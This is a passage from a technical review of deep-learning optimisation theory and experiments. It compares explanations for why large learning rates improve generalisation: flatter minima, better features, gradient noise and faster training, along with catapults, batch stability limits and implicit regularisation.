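between the data points, where t is the number of steps. The learning rate appears only in the product ηt, which is physical time. Whatever the rate, the boundary between the classes ends up at |x| = 1/2, and a larger rate just makes the network confident sooner. The proof covers two neurons and one-dimensional inputs, and leaves wider networks open.

Networks trained with cross-entropy can also leave the lazy regime without large steps. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, explain that the outputs must grow without limit to fit labels that assign all probability to one class, so the weights eventually move too far for the linear approximation to hold, even with infinitesimal steps. They prove that wide networks in the neural tangent parametrisation stay lazy if a penalty keeps the weights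 near their initial values, or if the labels give every class some probability. Haas and colleagues keep the number of steps fixed as the width grows, but given enough time, a small-step network may leave the lazy regime too, so part of the effect of a large rate is to make this happen sooner.

### What happens to the test loss

Growing outputs don't destabilise training, but they can raise the test loss by making mistakes more confident. At a width of 10,000 and α = 1/2, the outputs for two classes can differ by about 100. If 1% of the test examples were wrong by that margin, they would add about 1 to the average test loss, which is more than the total loss of 0.69 for a two-class network that always gives both classes equal probability.

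Haas and colleagues leave open how this growth affects generalisation. They suggest that it may partly explain why networks are overconfident, and that wide μP networks might be better calibrated, with predicted probabilities that more closely match how often they are right, but they did not test this. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, networks whose outputs grow with width had about the same test accuracy as μP networks, but accuracy does not measure overconfidence. The GPT models are not a good test either, because their outputs did not grow as the infinite-width theory predicts when trained with AdamW at learning rates of order 1/n. This is because the vocabulary is much larger than the width.

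Developers of large language models already guard against growing outputs, for instance with a penalty called the z-loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists diverging outputs among the proposed causes of loss spikes, and such outputs can overflow at limited numerical precision. Haas and colleagues still recommend μP learning rates for scaling up, because their results explain why the standard parametrisation works but do not make it predictable.

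There is better evidence that *losing* features harms generalisation. In the artificial data, only two of each example's 100 inputs determined the class, and a network had to adapt its input layer to find them. With cross-entropy, networks with one hidden layer could keep the same learning rate as width grew, and their validation accuracy stayed good. With a second hidden layer, the rate had to shrink like 1/√n, the input layer stopped learning, and wider networks generalised worse. With squared error, all of this happened at either depth.

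Kosson and colleagues found that as ResNets trained with AdamW on ImageNet became wider, smaller relative changes to the hidden representations gave the lowest training loss, while larger changes gave the lowest validation loss. Faster training therefore cannot explain the difference. They treat it as a possible regularising effect of higher learning rates and do not relate those rates to 2/λ₀.

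## The view that gradient noise does the work

Most networks are trained on mini-batches, so a larger learning rate η also makes the weight updates noisier. On the noise view, large learning rates help because this noise moves training out of poor minima, an effect that grows with the ratio of η to the batch size B. If noise fully explains the benefit, exceeding the stability limit has little to do with it.

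### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

The gradient of a mini-batch is the full gradient plus a random error. For a single weight, let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one training example to the next. Averaging over B examples reduces the variance of the error to σ²/B. A step multiplies the error by η, so it adds η²σ²/B to the variance of the weight. Covering a physical time T takes T/η steps, and if their errors are independent, the total is

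(T/η) × η²σ²/B = Tσ² × η/B.

Doubling the learning rate therefore adds as much noise as halving the batch size.

*Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) gives the noise scale as η(m/B − 1), where m is the number of training examples. It is zero for full-batch training. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the noise scale is 39 with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128. Making the batches ten times larger reduces it to 3.8, and dividing the learning rate by ten reduces it to 3.9, so either change should reduce the fluctuations in training by about the same amount. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses "noise scale" differently, for a recommended batch size, which falls when η rises.

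The parabola shows how noise could keep a network out of a poor minimum. The weight never comes to rest, and its average loss above the minimum settles at

ησ² / (2B(2 − ηλ)).

Far below the stability limit, the excess loss is about ησ²/(4B), so the weight soon leaves a dip much shallower than that. Near the limit, the factor 2 − ηλ in the denominator approaches zero, and the same noise raises the excess loss far more. The excess loss is 19 times larger at ηλ = 1.9 than at ηλ = 0.1, so sharp valleys are harder to stay in than flat ones.

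Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) found that in small image classifiers, the shape of the noise closely matched the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each weight. The paper's theory assumes that the size of the noise follows η/B exactly, but the measured size did not.

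Undertraining does not easily explain some of the evidence for the noise view. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and that this best batch size grew in proportion to ηm, as the noise scale predicts. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 updates at every batch size, choosing the best learning rate for each. Test accuracy fell from 94.9% with batches of 2,048 to 92.5% with batches of 16,384, although very large batches reached lower training losses. At a batch size of 64, training for 128 times as many epochs reduced the best learning rate for training loss by a factor of 16, but reduced the best learning rate for test accuracy by only a factor of 2.

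The ratio η/B governs training only while the learning rate is small enough. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) reports that, at typical batch sizes, the learning rate that gives the best test accuracy is still within that range.

### A penalty hidden in the step size

A finite step size also changes the average path of training. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked this out for full-batch descent. With infinitely small steps, the weights follow a smooth path, and over a time η they move by

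−η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

up to smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L only. To make the smooth path agree with the step, one has to add −½ηH∇L to its direction of motion. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², this is the same as following the smooth path on a different loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

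Gradient descent therefore behaves as though the loss included a penalty on steep regions that grows with η. In a model with two weights a and b that fits one example with input 1, the penalty is ½η(a² + b²)L. It pushes training towards solutions where a² + b², the curvature, is small.

On the parabola with ηλ = 0.1, a step multiplies the weight by 0.9. The smooth path on the original loss multiplies it by 0.905, and the path on the modified loss by 0.9003. The correction is accurate at this step size but fails at large ones. At ηλ = 3, a step flips the weight's sign and doubles its size, while the modified path shrinks it almost to zero. Adding more correction terms doesn't help, because on the parabola their sum converges only for ηλ below 1, half the stability limit.

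Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to mini-batches that together cover every example once per epoch. Averaged over the order of the batches, training follows the smooth path on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B)Γ,

provided B is much smaller than m. Γ is the variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all the weights. If two batches have gradients of 1 and −1, the full gradient is zero and full-batch descent pays no penalty, but mini-batch training pays η/4. It avoids places where the examples pull in different directions. The ratio η/B appears again, this time in front of a predictable penalty. To first order, the random errors cancel over an epoch, since every ordering of the batches adds up to the same total.

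Neither penalty has quite the effect first attributed to gradient noise. Barrett and Dherin point out that every local minimum of the loss is also a local minimum of their modified loss, so their penalty can't move a network out of one. When a network can fit every example perfectly, both penalties are zero at every solution that does so. They can therefore affect which solution training reaches only by changing the path it takes.

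Smith and colleagues tested the mini-batch penalty by adding it to the loss of a small Wide ResNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. Without the penalty, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 1/64, 16 times the best rate for training accuracy. They then fixed the learning rate at 1/512 and varied the strength of the penalty. The penalty improved test accuracy, and the best strength was 1/64, the same value as the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy without it. With the penalty at that strength, a learning rate of 1/256 was best for both training and test accuracy.

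The agreement is impressive because the formula shouldn't apply here. Its derivation assumes that η times the number of batches per epoch is small, but at a learning rate of 1/64 with about 1,560 batches, the product is about 24. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is extreme and that it misses the oscillations near instability.

The penalty also depends on the optimiser. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the corresponding term for Adam involves the sum of the absolute gradients and typically works against reducing them. A hidden penalty on gradients is therefore unlikely to explain the gains of the small vision transformer that Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained with Adam.

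### Each batch has its own stability limit

At high learning rates, gradient noise can also cause instability. Each batch has its own loss surface, with its own curvature and stability limit, so a learning rate that is stable for the whole dataset can be too large for one batch.

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give an example that uses the solvable linear network with two training inputs, 1 and 3, both with target 0. Each step uses one example, drawn with probability 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. For an input s, a step multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλs², where λ is the kernel for an input of 1. With η = 0.3 and λ = 4/3:

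- **Input 1** multiplies the output by 0.6.
- **Input 3** multiplies it by −2.6.
- **The full dataset**, weighted by the same probabilities, multiplies it by −0.68.

Full-batch descent converges, and after ten steps the output is 2% of its original size. With single-example steps, a typical ten include six on the first input and four on the second, which together multiply the output's size by 0.6⁶ × 2.6⁴, or about 2.1. The output therefore doubles about every ten steps until it is large enough to start a catapult.

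Gradient noise can also prevent a catapult. Suppose the inputs are 5.92 and 3.74, drawn with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and that η = 0.1 and λ = 1. Each full-batch step then increases the size of the output by 24%. A single-example step multiplies that size by 2.5 for the first input or 0.4 for the second, so ten typical steps, four on the first input and six on the second, shrink the output to about a sixth of its original size.

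Zhu and colleagues looked for batch limits in networks trained with squared error. In one test, they trained on one example per step and chose a learning rate above the limit of only one example. The loss spiked only when that example came up. They then trained a shallow network on 128 CIFAR-10 images with batches of 32. At a learning rate of 0.1, below the limit of every batch, the loss fell without spikes. At 0.8, above the limit of some batches, the loss spiked often. Of the steps on which the training loss rose, 97% had a learning rate above the current batch's limit, compared with 96% for a five-layer fully connected network and 95% for a convolutional one.

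These percentages give the share of loss increases that came with a violated limit, not the share of violations that led to an increase. If most steps violated their limit, a high percentage would be weak evidence of a link between the two. The largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel provides stronger evidence. It dropped sharply at each spike and mostly rose or stayed level in between, which is the pattern expected from catapults but not from random fluctuations.

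Curvature varies more between small batches than between large ones, so the learning rate exceeds a small batch's stability limit more often. This would explain why batch size affected these networks' test performance when the learning rate was half the full-batch stability limit, but hardly affected it at a fortieth of that limit. At the higher rate, a batch becomes unstable if its curvature is more than twice that of the full batch, but at the lower rate it would have to be more than forty times as large. The hidden penalty also predicts that batch size matters less at the lower rate, because the penalty is twenty times weaker there.

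### The edge of stochastic stability

With mini-batches, the curvature λ usually levels off below 2/η, which seems to suggest that such runs are stable. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different curvature reaches 2/η instead. They call it batch sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²].

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one batch, and E is the average over batches. Each batch contributes the curvature of its own loss along its own gradient, and batches with larger gradients get more weight. In the example with inputs 1 and 3, the full-batch curvature is 5.6, below the limit of 2/η ≈ 6.7. Batch sharpness is about 11.8 when the output is small, because the second input has the higher curvature and the larger gradient.

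Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with squared error, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size, while λ stopped rising at a lower level. This level was lower for smaller batches. They found no simple formula for the level, partly because it depends on the path training took.

Mini-batch training always oscillates, even on a quadratic with low curvature, so oscillation alone doesn't show that a run is at an edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished oscillation caused by noise from oscillation caused by curvature by changing the settings partway through training. When noise is the cause, a larger step makes the weights swing a little wider and settle again, but when curvature is the cause, it triggers a catapult. In their networks, catapults followed only when the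 change came after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Reducing the batch size also triggered them, even though λ was below 2/η before and after the change.

They also replaced mini-batches with full-batch descent plus artificial Gaussian noise. Even when the noise had the same variance in each weight as the real gradient noise, λ did not level off well below 2/η as it does with mini-batches. It leveled off there only when they randomly reweighted the examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient. Standard noise models omit this change in curvature because they represent each step as a gradient step on the full loss plus random noise.

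The measurements don't always fit this closely. In an experiment from *SGD at the Edge of Stability* with 2/η = 200 and batches of 100, batch sharpness was about 183. The full-batch curvature was about 200, only 4% lower than the 208 measured in full-batch descent. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the idea to SGD with momentum, where the behaviour also depends on the batch size.

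Andreyev and Beneventano explain why smaller batches lead to flatter solutions, but they leave open how the regime affects test performance and whether it is benign.

### Why a large drop in curvature needs a spike

If noise could gradually wear down the curvature, spikes might be an unimportant side effect. Gess and Heydecker proved that in their model it almost never does. They studied the solvable linear network with several inputs, all with target 0, and one example per step. As in full-batch training, the curvature hardly changes until the output approaches √(n/η), where n is the width. If the output never exceeds a size M, the probability that the curvature drops by a fixed amount is at most about

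exp(−c(n/(ηM²))^β),

where c and β are positive constants. For a wide network and a modest M, this is practically zero.

Large spikes are much more likely. In some cases, such as inputs 1 and 3 above, the output grows on average and a spike is almost certain. In others, the output usually shrinks, and a spike occurs only after an unlucky series of draws. The probability of such a series falls only as a power of the width. In one dataset with three examples, it was still about one in four at a width of 10¹² because the exponent was small.

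Higher curvature can also make spikes rarer. In that dataset, spikes were most likely at a curvature of about 3.14/η and less likely at 2.60/η and 3.95/η.

The results also hold for some ReLU networks with a special starting condition. They concern only how the curvature falls, not how well the network does on new data, and because every target is zero, there is little to generalise.

### Full-batch training that matches SGD

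Lewkowycz and colleagues found gains from large steps without any gradient noise, but on only 512 images of digits. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and, in stages, matched a strong SGD baseline.

| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
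| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a new schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping, which shortens a step when the gradient is unusually large, limited the damage from loss spikes but didn't remove them. Clipping and longer training together closed about 90% of the gap, so most of the apparent benefit of noise came from a failure to optimise the full-batch network properly. Simple artificial noise didn't close the gap. In the original 300-step set-up, one kind raised accuracy to 79% and another lowered it to 61%.

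The runs in the table still used randomly altered images, another source of noise. Geiping and colleagues removed this noise by preparing ten altered copies of each image before training and reusing them throughout. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same enlarged dataset reached 95.20%.

Random sampling is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy on this task. But the last stage used a penalty that Smith and colleagues had derived from mini-batch training. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks and penalised the squared gradient of each block, which small batches do implicitly. The best defence of the noise view is that the full-batch network caught up only after the average effect of mini-batches was added to its loss as an explicit term. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already applies it implicitly.

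At the original learning rate, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70% with blocks of 128 images and to 94.97% with blocks of 32. In this network, doubling the learning rate improved accuracy only in combination with the penalty. Without the penalty, it slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%. Together, the two changes added less than two percentage points, which removed about 30% of the remaining errors. The penalty also kept training stable over a wider range of learning rates.

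### More noise at a small learning rate

If large steps help only by amplifying noise, small steps with extra noise should work as well. Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022) tested this in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* by using each mini-batch for ten consecutive steps at a tenth of the learning rate. Together, the ten small steps move the weights about as far to fit that batch as one large step would. They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, at 0.001 with ten repeats, and at 0.001 without repeats for ten times as many epochs. Training with repeats did better than ordinary training at 0.001 but worse than training at 0.01. In both small-rate runs, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was at least as large as in the large-rate run, so undertraining is an unlikely explanation.

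Smith and colleagues had found the same with a Wide ResNet. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with 16 steps per batch, even though they chose the best learning rate for each and the runs that repeated batches took 16 times as many steps.

Mohtashami and colleagues also tested large steps without sampling noise. They trained a network at a small learning rate until it was near a minimum, then switched to full-batch gradient descent. At a rate of 0.001, the network continued towards that minimum. At 0.01, the loss spiked and the weights moved in a different direction, and they continued that way even after the rate returned to 0.001. The experiment compared only paths and training losses, so it doesn't show that the larger rate led to a lower test loss.

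These results are strong evidence against the idea that only the amount of gradient noise matters. They are weaker evidence against the hidden penalty explanation, because repeating a batch preserves the noise but weakens the penalty. Smith and colleagues calculate that the penalty depends on the size of each step, so taking 16 small steps per batch reduces it by a factor of 16.

Repeating a batch at a lower learning rate also removes the instability. Suppose a batch has a curvature of 300 in some direction. One step at 0.01 multiplies the error in that direction by −2, so the network overshoots. Ten steps at 0.001 multiply it by 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. If the learning rate stays the same, Gess and Heydecker expect repeats to make spikes more likely, because each overshoot leads to another on the same batch. In the Wide ResNet of Smith and colleagues, more repeats did lower the largest stable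 learning rate, so larger steps could not make up for the lost accuracy.

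## The view that large steps mainly train faster

Large steps may improve test loss simply because they train the network faster. A compute budget usually fixes the number of updates, and a network trained at a higher learning rate makes more progress in that number. Its training loss ends lower, so its test loss does too. On this view, large steps do not specifically favor solutions that generalize well, and flatness, features and noise are secondary.

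A quadratic loss illustrates the argument. Reducing the error in a shallow direction with eigenvalue λᵢ to 1% of its starting value takes about 4.6/(ηλᵢ) steps. For a direction a thousand times shallower than the steepest, that is about 2,300 steps at a learning rate of 2/λ₀. If a catapult lets the network train at 12/λ₀ and leaves the shallow direction unchanged, the same reduction takes only about 380 steps. On this view, the catapult matters only because it makes the higher rate possible.

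If large learning rates help only by training faster, runs at different rates should have about the same test loss whenever they have the same training loss, and the advantage of large rates should shrink as the slower runs get more steps. The plain convolutional network of Lewkowycz and colleagues fits this view, since the advantage disappeared when runs were compared at equal physical time (learning rate times number of steps).

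### Training on each example once

When a language model trains on each text only once, every batch is new to it before the update. If the training and test text come from the same source, the model's loss on each new batch equals its test loss on average, so the training curve is a noisy estimate of the test curve.

The usual way to separate faster training from better generalisation is to compare test losses at equal training loss. That comparison cannot separate them here, because the training and test losses agree regardless of how the learning rate has affected the weights. The lower held-out loss in the Muon runs of Chen and colleagues could therefore come from either faster training or better generalisation.

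Standard training curves don't show the finished model's loss on the text it has already used. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, construct a case in which this loss behaves very differently from the loss the curves show. A linear model trains with squared error on 100 examples. Each input has one informative coordinate, with the same value in every training example, and 50,000 irrelevant ones. The irrelevant parts of any two training examples are perpendicular.

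An update multiplies the error on the example it uses by 1 − 50,100η. It multiplies the error on an unused example by 1 − 100η, because the two examples share only the informative coordinate. At η = 0.0002 these factors are about −9 and 0.98, so the error on unused examples shrinks steadily even though each update badly overshoots the example it trains on.

The table follows from their formulas. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1 in both columns.

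| | Error on the 100 used examples | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One pass at η = 0.00001 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| One pass at η = 0.0002 | 23.7 | 0.07 |
| Exact fit to all examples | 0 | 0.70 |

The higher rate is about five times the stability limit for repeated training on one example. It gives by far the best test error and by far the worst training error, a combination that Ranade and Sahai call benign misfitting. A second pass over the same examples at that rate makes both errors worse.

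The claim that test loss falls because training loss falls is therefore true almost by definition if training loss means the loss on incoming batches, but it can be false if it means the loss on examples already used. This is weak evidence about language models, since the model is linear, its inputs are perpendicular by design, and the paper has no language-model experiments. Still, one could train a language model at two learning rates and measure each finished model's loss on its own training text.

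### Why oscillation pays off in logistic regression

The best-developed theory of faster training concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier with the logistic loss. It assumes that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes and that no input vector is longer than 1. The margin γ is the greatest distance such a boundary can have from its nearest example. The curvature of the loss never exceeds 1/4 under these assumptions, so classical theory guarantees that the loss falls at any learning rate below 8.

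A data set might have two examples of the same class, with inputs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.5). If both weights start at zero, the initial curvature is 0.133, so the stability limit for this data set is 15.

| Step | Loss at η = 4 | Loss at η = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.043 |

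The two examples pull the second weight in opposite directions. At η = 40 that weight oscillates, and for three steps the model misclassifies one example or the other. But both examples pull the first weight up. It goes from 0 to 4.0, 7.1, 10.7 and 14.6, and at step 4 the model classifies both examples correctly.

The low loss then keeps the run stable. If the model gives the wrong class a probability of q, that example's loss is −ln(1 − q), which is at least q. The example adds at most q(1 − q) to the curvature, which is no more than q. Averaging over the examples shows that the curvature λ can't exceed the loss, so once the loss is below 1/η, the curvature is also below 1/η, which is half the stability limit of 2/η.

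*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) connects this behaviour to self-stabilisation, the feedback that also operates at the edge of stability.

### How much faster

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) that for large η the oscillation ends within a number of steps proportional to η. The loss then falls like 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors, where t counts the steps since the oscillation ended. A higher rate therefore prolongs the oscillation but makes the loss fall faster afterward. For a budget of T steps, they balance these effects by making η proportional to T, which brings the loss down to order (ln T)²/T².

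They also give a data set of two examples, much like the one above, on which no constant learning rate can do this without oscillating. If the loss never rises during the run, it is at least of order 1/T after T steps. With 10,000 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a loss of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸.

The product ηt is physical time. By the theorem, the loss falls in proportion to physical time at any learning rate, so a large η trains faster by fitting more physical time into the same number of steps. A comparison at equal physical time should therefore remove most of the gain, but it may not fully equalise training progress above the stability limit. In the two-example problem, six steps at η = 40 reduce the loss to 0.043, while 60 steps at η = 4, which cover the same physical time, reduce it only to about 0.11. This is because the oscillating run keeps misclassifying examples,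 and misclassified examples have larger gradients.

Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the required width depends on the learning rate. So under logistic loss, a lazy network can train above the stability limit without the large change in the kernel that this would require under squared error.

An L2 penalty makes the problem harder because the loss then has a finite minimum, and gradient descent can't settle there if η is too large. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) still finds a large gain. Let κ be the condition number, roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent needs on the order of κ updates with small steps, and large steps can reduce this to order √κ. For κ = 10,000, that is about 100 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring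 constants and logarithms. Plain gradient descent thus matches the rate of Nesterov's momentum. This result requires a very weak penalty, at most of order 1/m² for m training examples. For stronger penalties, the proven number of updates is of order κ^(2/3), or about 460 in the same example.

Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, return to the problem without a penalty and show that the oscillation can end much sooner than the earlier proof suggested. Under the earlier result, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/√ε steps, while under theirs, with η = 1/ε, it takes on the order of (ln 1/ε)^p steps, where p depends on the margin and on how many independent directions the inputs span. If the inputs span at most two independent directions, p is zero and the number of steps doesn't depend on ε.

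The improvement is of limited use for most data. With a margin of 0.1 and inputs that span at least 114 directions, Gong and Li's formula gives p = 228. The new bound then improves on 1/√ε only at losses below about 10⁻¹⁶³⁰, even ignoring constants. They prove no lower bound, so training may be far faster in practice than the new bound guarantees.

*SGD with Large Learning Rates* (Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the loss is low enough, mini-batch noise is unlikely ever to make a settled run oscillate again. With η proportional to T, SGD reaches a loss of order 1/T² with high probability, which also removes the logarithmic factor from the full-batch result. The theorem covers linear classifiers and two-layer networks with any number of classes, as long as the data are separable. For the networks, each unit's activation function must have a slope between 1/(1 + γ) and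 1, where γ is the margin. At a margin of 0.1, the slope can't fall below about 0.91, so the units are almost linear. This excludes ordinary ReLU units, which have a slope of zero for negative inputs.

### Training loss is not test loss

The accelerated rates of Wu and colleagues (2024), Gong and Li, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues are all for training loss. Low training loss gives some assurance about new data, through standard bounds that hold for any sufficiently simple classifier. But Wu and colleagues could not prove that the fast runs find a boundary with a good margin, because their bound on weight size grows with the learning rate η. Their results for SGD on a stream of fresh examples cover test loss, averaged over the run, but don't establish a comparable speed-up for it.

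The 2025 paper comes closer for full-batch training. If the whole population of examples is separable, large steps and a suitable penalty reduce the best known upper bound on test loss to its statistical limit in about m^(2/3) steps, where m is the number of training examples. Without either the large steps or the penalty, this takes about m steps. With a million examples, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, again ignoring constants. This still compares upper bounds, and the gain is in computing time.

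Large steps may even make the decision boundary worse. Tarmoun and colleagues show that, for some data, the swings leave a component of the weights pointing away from the maximum-margin direction. The weights have the right direction in the limit of infinite training time, but the error persists at any finite time, and large steps can amplify it. A fast run could therefore have a lower training loss but a less favourable boundary.

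### A test with different rates for different layers

In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) measured how closely improvements in test accuracy follow improvements in training loss. They trained image classifiers with lower learning rates in some layers than in others, and compared each with a control that used the same rate in every layer. The main experiments used six architectures on CIFAR-10.

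Across 21 settings that differed in experiment, architecture or base rate, the change in test accuracy after 10 epochs correlated almost perfectly with the change in training loss (r = −0.996). The rank correlation was −0.983, so a few extreme settings can't explain the correlation.

They also changed the base rate, which is better evidence of cause and effect. At a base rate of 0.01, lowering the rate equally in all layers reduced test accuracy in all six architectures, by 2.9 percentage points on average. At 0.1, the same relative cut raised accuracy in four of the six, with an average gain of 1.8 points over all six. One would expect this if the networks were training too slowly at 0.01 and several were past their best rate at 0.1.

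Training continued to 100 epochs for three architectures, by which time their training loss was within 0.005 of the control's. The remaining differences in test accuracy correlated with the generalisation gap instead (r = −0.999). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only three points and the gap is defined as training accuracy minus test accuracy. If training accuracy is equal, any difference in test accuracy is also a difference in the gap.

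ConvNeXt did 3.4 points better with layerwise learning rates than with the uniform rate, while the other two architectures did slightly worse. But ConvNeXt with layerwise rates did 2.4 points worse than a control with a properly tuned learning rate and optimiser.

Vysyaraju and colleagues never raised a layer's learning rate above the base rate, and they did not test what happens when a run crosses the stability limit. Their results support the faster-training view for short runs but don't show whether it also holds for a network that goes through a catapult.

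### Runs that have all fitted the training data

Faster training can't explain a difference in test performance between two runs that both reached nearly zero training loss. It also can't explain the Wide ResNet results of Lewkowycz and colleagues, in which the runs with low learning rates had higher training accuracy at equal physical time but did worse on the test set.

Runs with 100% training accuracy may still be at different stages of training, since the decision boundary can keep moving under cross-entropy. A defender of the view could reasonably raise this objection to experiments that match only training accuracy, but it is weaker when the training losses also match.

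Even then, several mechanisms could be at work. Ranade and Sahai distinguish five ways in which step size or noise can affect generalisation.

| Mechanism | Needs gradient noise? | Involves changing curvature? | Reuses examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, stopped early, act like a penalty on large weights | No | No | Usually |
| Step size changes which errors remain | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
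| Noise steers training towards certain minima, such as flat ones | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Instability interacts with curvature, as in a catapult | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh examples build up a shared signal | No | No | No |

When a larger learning rate changes which errors remain, it is easy to mistake the result for a better minimum. Suppose the training loss is ½(10a² + b²) and the test loss is ½(a² + b²), so errors in a count less toward the test loss than toward the training loss. The weights a and b both start at 1, and the stability limit is a learning rate of 0.2.

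| Learning rate | Steps | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 116 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.19 | 22 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

The small steps quickly remove the error in a, the steep direction, and leave an error in b. At η = 0.19, a is still oscillating when the error in b has almost gone. The large-step run reaches the same training loss five times faster and with a tenth of the test loss, although it never crosses the stability limit and there is only one minimum. If the test loss had given extra weight to a, the large steps would have had the higher test loss. Ranade and Sahai credit both Nakkiran, and Beugnot and colleagues, with similar results for linear regression and other quadratic problems. If both runs continue to zero training loss, they end at the same point and the difference disappears.

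## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that large learning rates often improve test performance, so another run that shows this doesn't favour any of them. Their predictions differ when an experiment changes only one factor. In the table, each row gives the prediction of one explanation considered alone, and "gain" means the advantage of a large learning rate over a small one.

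| View | Mini-batch noise removed | Training loss equalised | Curvature lowered by other means | Kernel frozen after the first steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter minima | Gain stays | Gain stays | Test performance improves too | Gain stays if curvature has already fallen |
| Better features | Gain stays if instability changes the kernel | Gain stays | Improves only if the kernel changes shape | Gain stays if the features have already formed |
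| Gradient noise | Gain disappears | Gain stays | No change if the noise is the same | Gain shrinks, because a linear model leaves noise little to choose between |
| Faster training | Gain stays for a fixed number of steps | Gain disappears | No change at equal training loss | No difference at equal training loss |

Some evidence for the first two columns already exists. The full-batch gains on 512 digits show that noise can't be the only cause. Speed can't be the only cause either, because Wide ResNets trained at low rates fitted the training data better but did worse on the test set. Test accuracy did follow training loss closely in the layerwise experiments, but those runs were short. Testing the other two columns requires experiments that directly manipulate the curvature or the kernel.

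### Lowering curvature by other means

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) trained a VGG-11 network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 at a range of learning rates. They used batches of 100 or 5,000 images, stopped each run at 99% training accuracy, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

With batches of 100, higher learning rates η lowered the curvature λ and raised test accuracy, consistent with the flat-minima view. With batches of 5,000, higher rates still lowered λ, which stayed close to 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. Some small-batch runs had much better test accuracy than large-batch runs that ended with almost the same λ. At intermediate batch sizes, the results changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

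This seems to support the noise view. By the formula η(m/B − 1), batches of 5,000 have about 55 times less noise than batches of 100 at the same learning rate. A second experiment also fits this view. Kaur and colleagues raised the learning rate and batch size together, for instance from 0.005 with batches of 100 to 0.025 with batches of 500. The curvature fell, but test accuracy stayed about the same, as expected if accuracy depends on the ratio η/B.

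Further experiments changed the curvature with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), batch normalisation, and dropout, which switches off some neurons at random at each step. The dropout runs trained a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

| Change | Curvature λ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
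| Higher rate and larger batches, same ratio | Falls | About the same |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 5,000 | Falls | No better, sometimes slightly worse |
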